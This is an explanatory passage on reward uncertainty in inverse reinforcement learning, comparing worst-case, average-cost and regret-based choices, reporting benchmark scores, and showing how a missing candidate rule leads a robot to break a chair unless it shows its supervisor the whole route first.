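One remedy is to average over only the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst tenth. A far-fetched candidate then counts in proportion to its probability. If its probability is 1 percent, it makes up a tenth of that part, so a penalty of 50 adds at most 5 points to the average.

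In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 random grids, with five short demonstrations in each. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100.

| How the learner estimated the distribution | Score when it planned for the average | Score when it planned for the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Slow sampling, close to exact | 75.4 | 75.8 |
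| Bajgar and colleagues' faster approximation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| An older approximation | −22.2 | 36.7 |

Caution did little harm when the distribution was accurate and helped greatly when it was overconfident. The older approximation's 90 percent intervals contained the true reward only 52 percent of the time.

Choosing by average cost avoids the paralysis but depends on the prior. The prior attributed earlier to a pretrained model puts 60 percent on "breaking glass" and 1 percent on "touching something blue". This gives route 1 an average cost of 7 and route 2 only 3.1, so the robot takes route 2. Even if every candidate gets equal weight, the averages depend on how the designer lists the candidates. If she splits "breaking glass" into three similar rules that all cover the drinking glass, three of five candidates penalize route 1. Its average cost rises to 7, and route 2's falls to 5. The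 worst case and the largest regret do not change, because they do not depend on how many candidates agree.

### Too few candidates

All these methods fail if the true rule is not on the list. Suppose the supervisor minds any breakage, and a new route loses 0.5 points before any penalty but involves breaking a wooden chair. None of the listed rules ("breaking glass", "breaking vases" and "touching blue objects") penalizes it. The route has the lowest average loss, the lowest worst-case loss and a regret of 0, so the robot takes it without asking anything. Under the true rule it loses 10.5 points, while route 2, on which nothing breaks, would have lost 3.

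Mindermann and colleagues observed this kind of false confidence. When the true reward contained interactions between features but the learner considered only weighted sums, it became confident and then did badly in new environments. When the learner also considered interactions, its questions worked well, even though each question still offered only weighted sums.

Unfamiliarity can serve as a warning sign. In Bou and colleagues' experiment, disagreement among plausible rewards rose with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This follows partly from the method, because when a reward is a weighted sum with uncertain weights, its variance grows as the features move away from their average. The distance measure also covers only recorded features, so it would miss an unlisted attribute such as the value of an antique.

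The robot can reduce this risk by showing the supervisor the whole route before it acts instead of asking about one candidate. She would then see the chair, although no candidate mentions it. If she objects to any breakage, the robot takes route 2 instead, which saves 7.5 points. If each interruption lowers the score by 0.5 points, showing her the route is worthwhile whenever the chance of such an objection is above about 7 percent. The robot must still predict that the chair will break, and the supervisor must look closely enough to notice.
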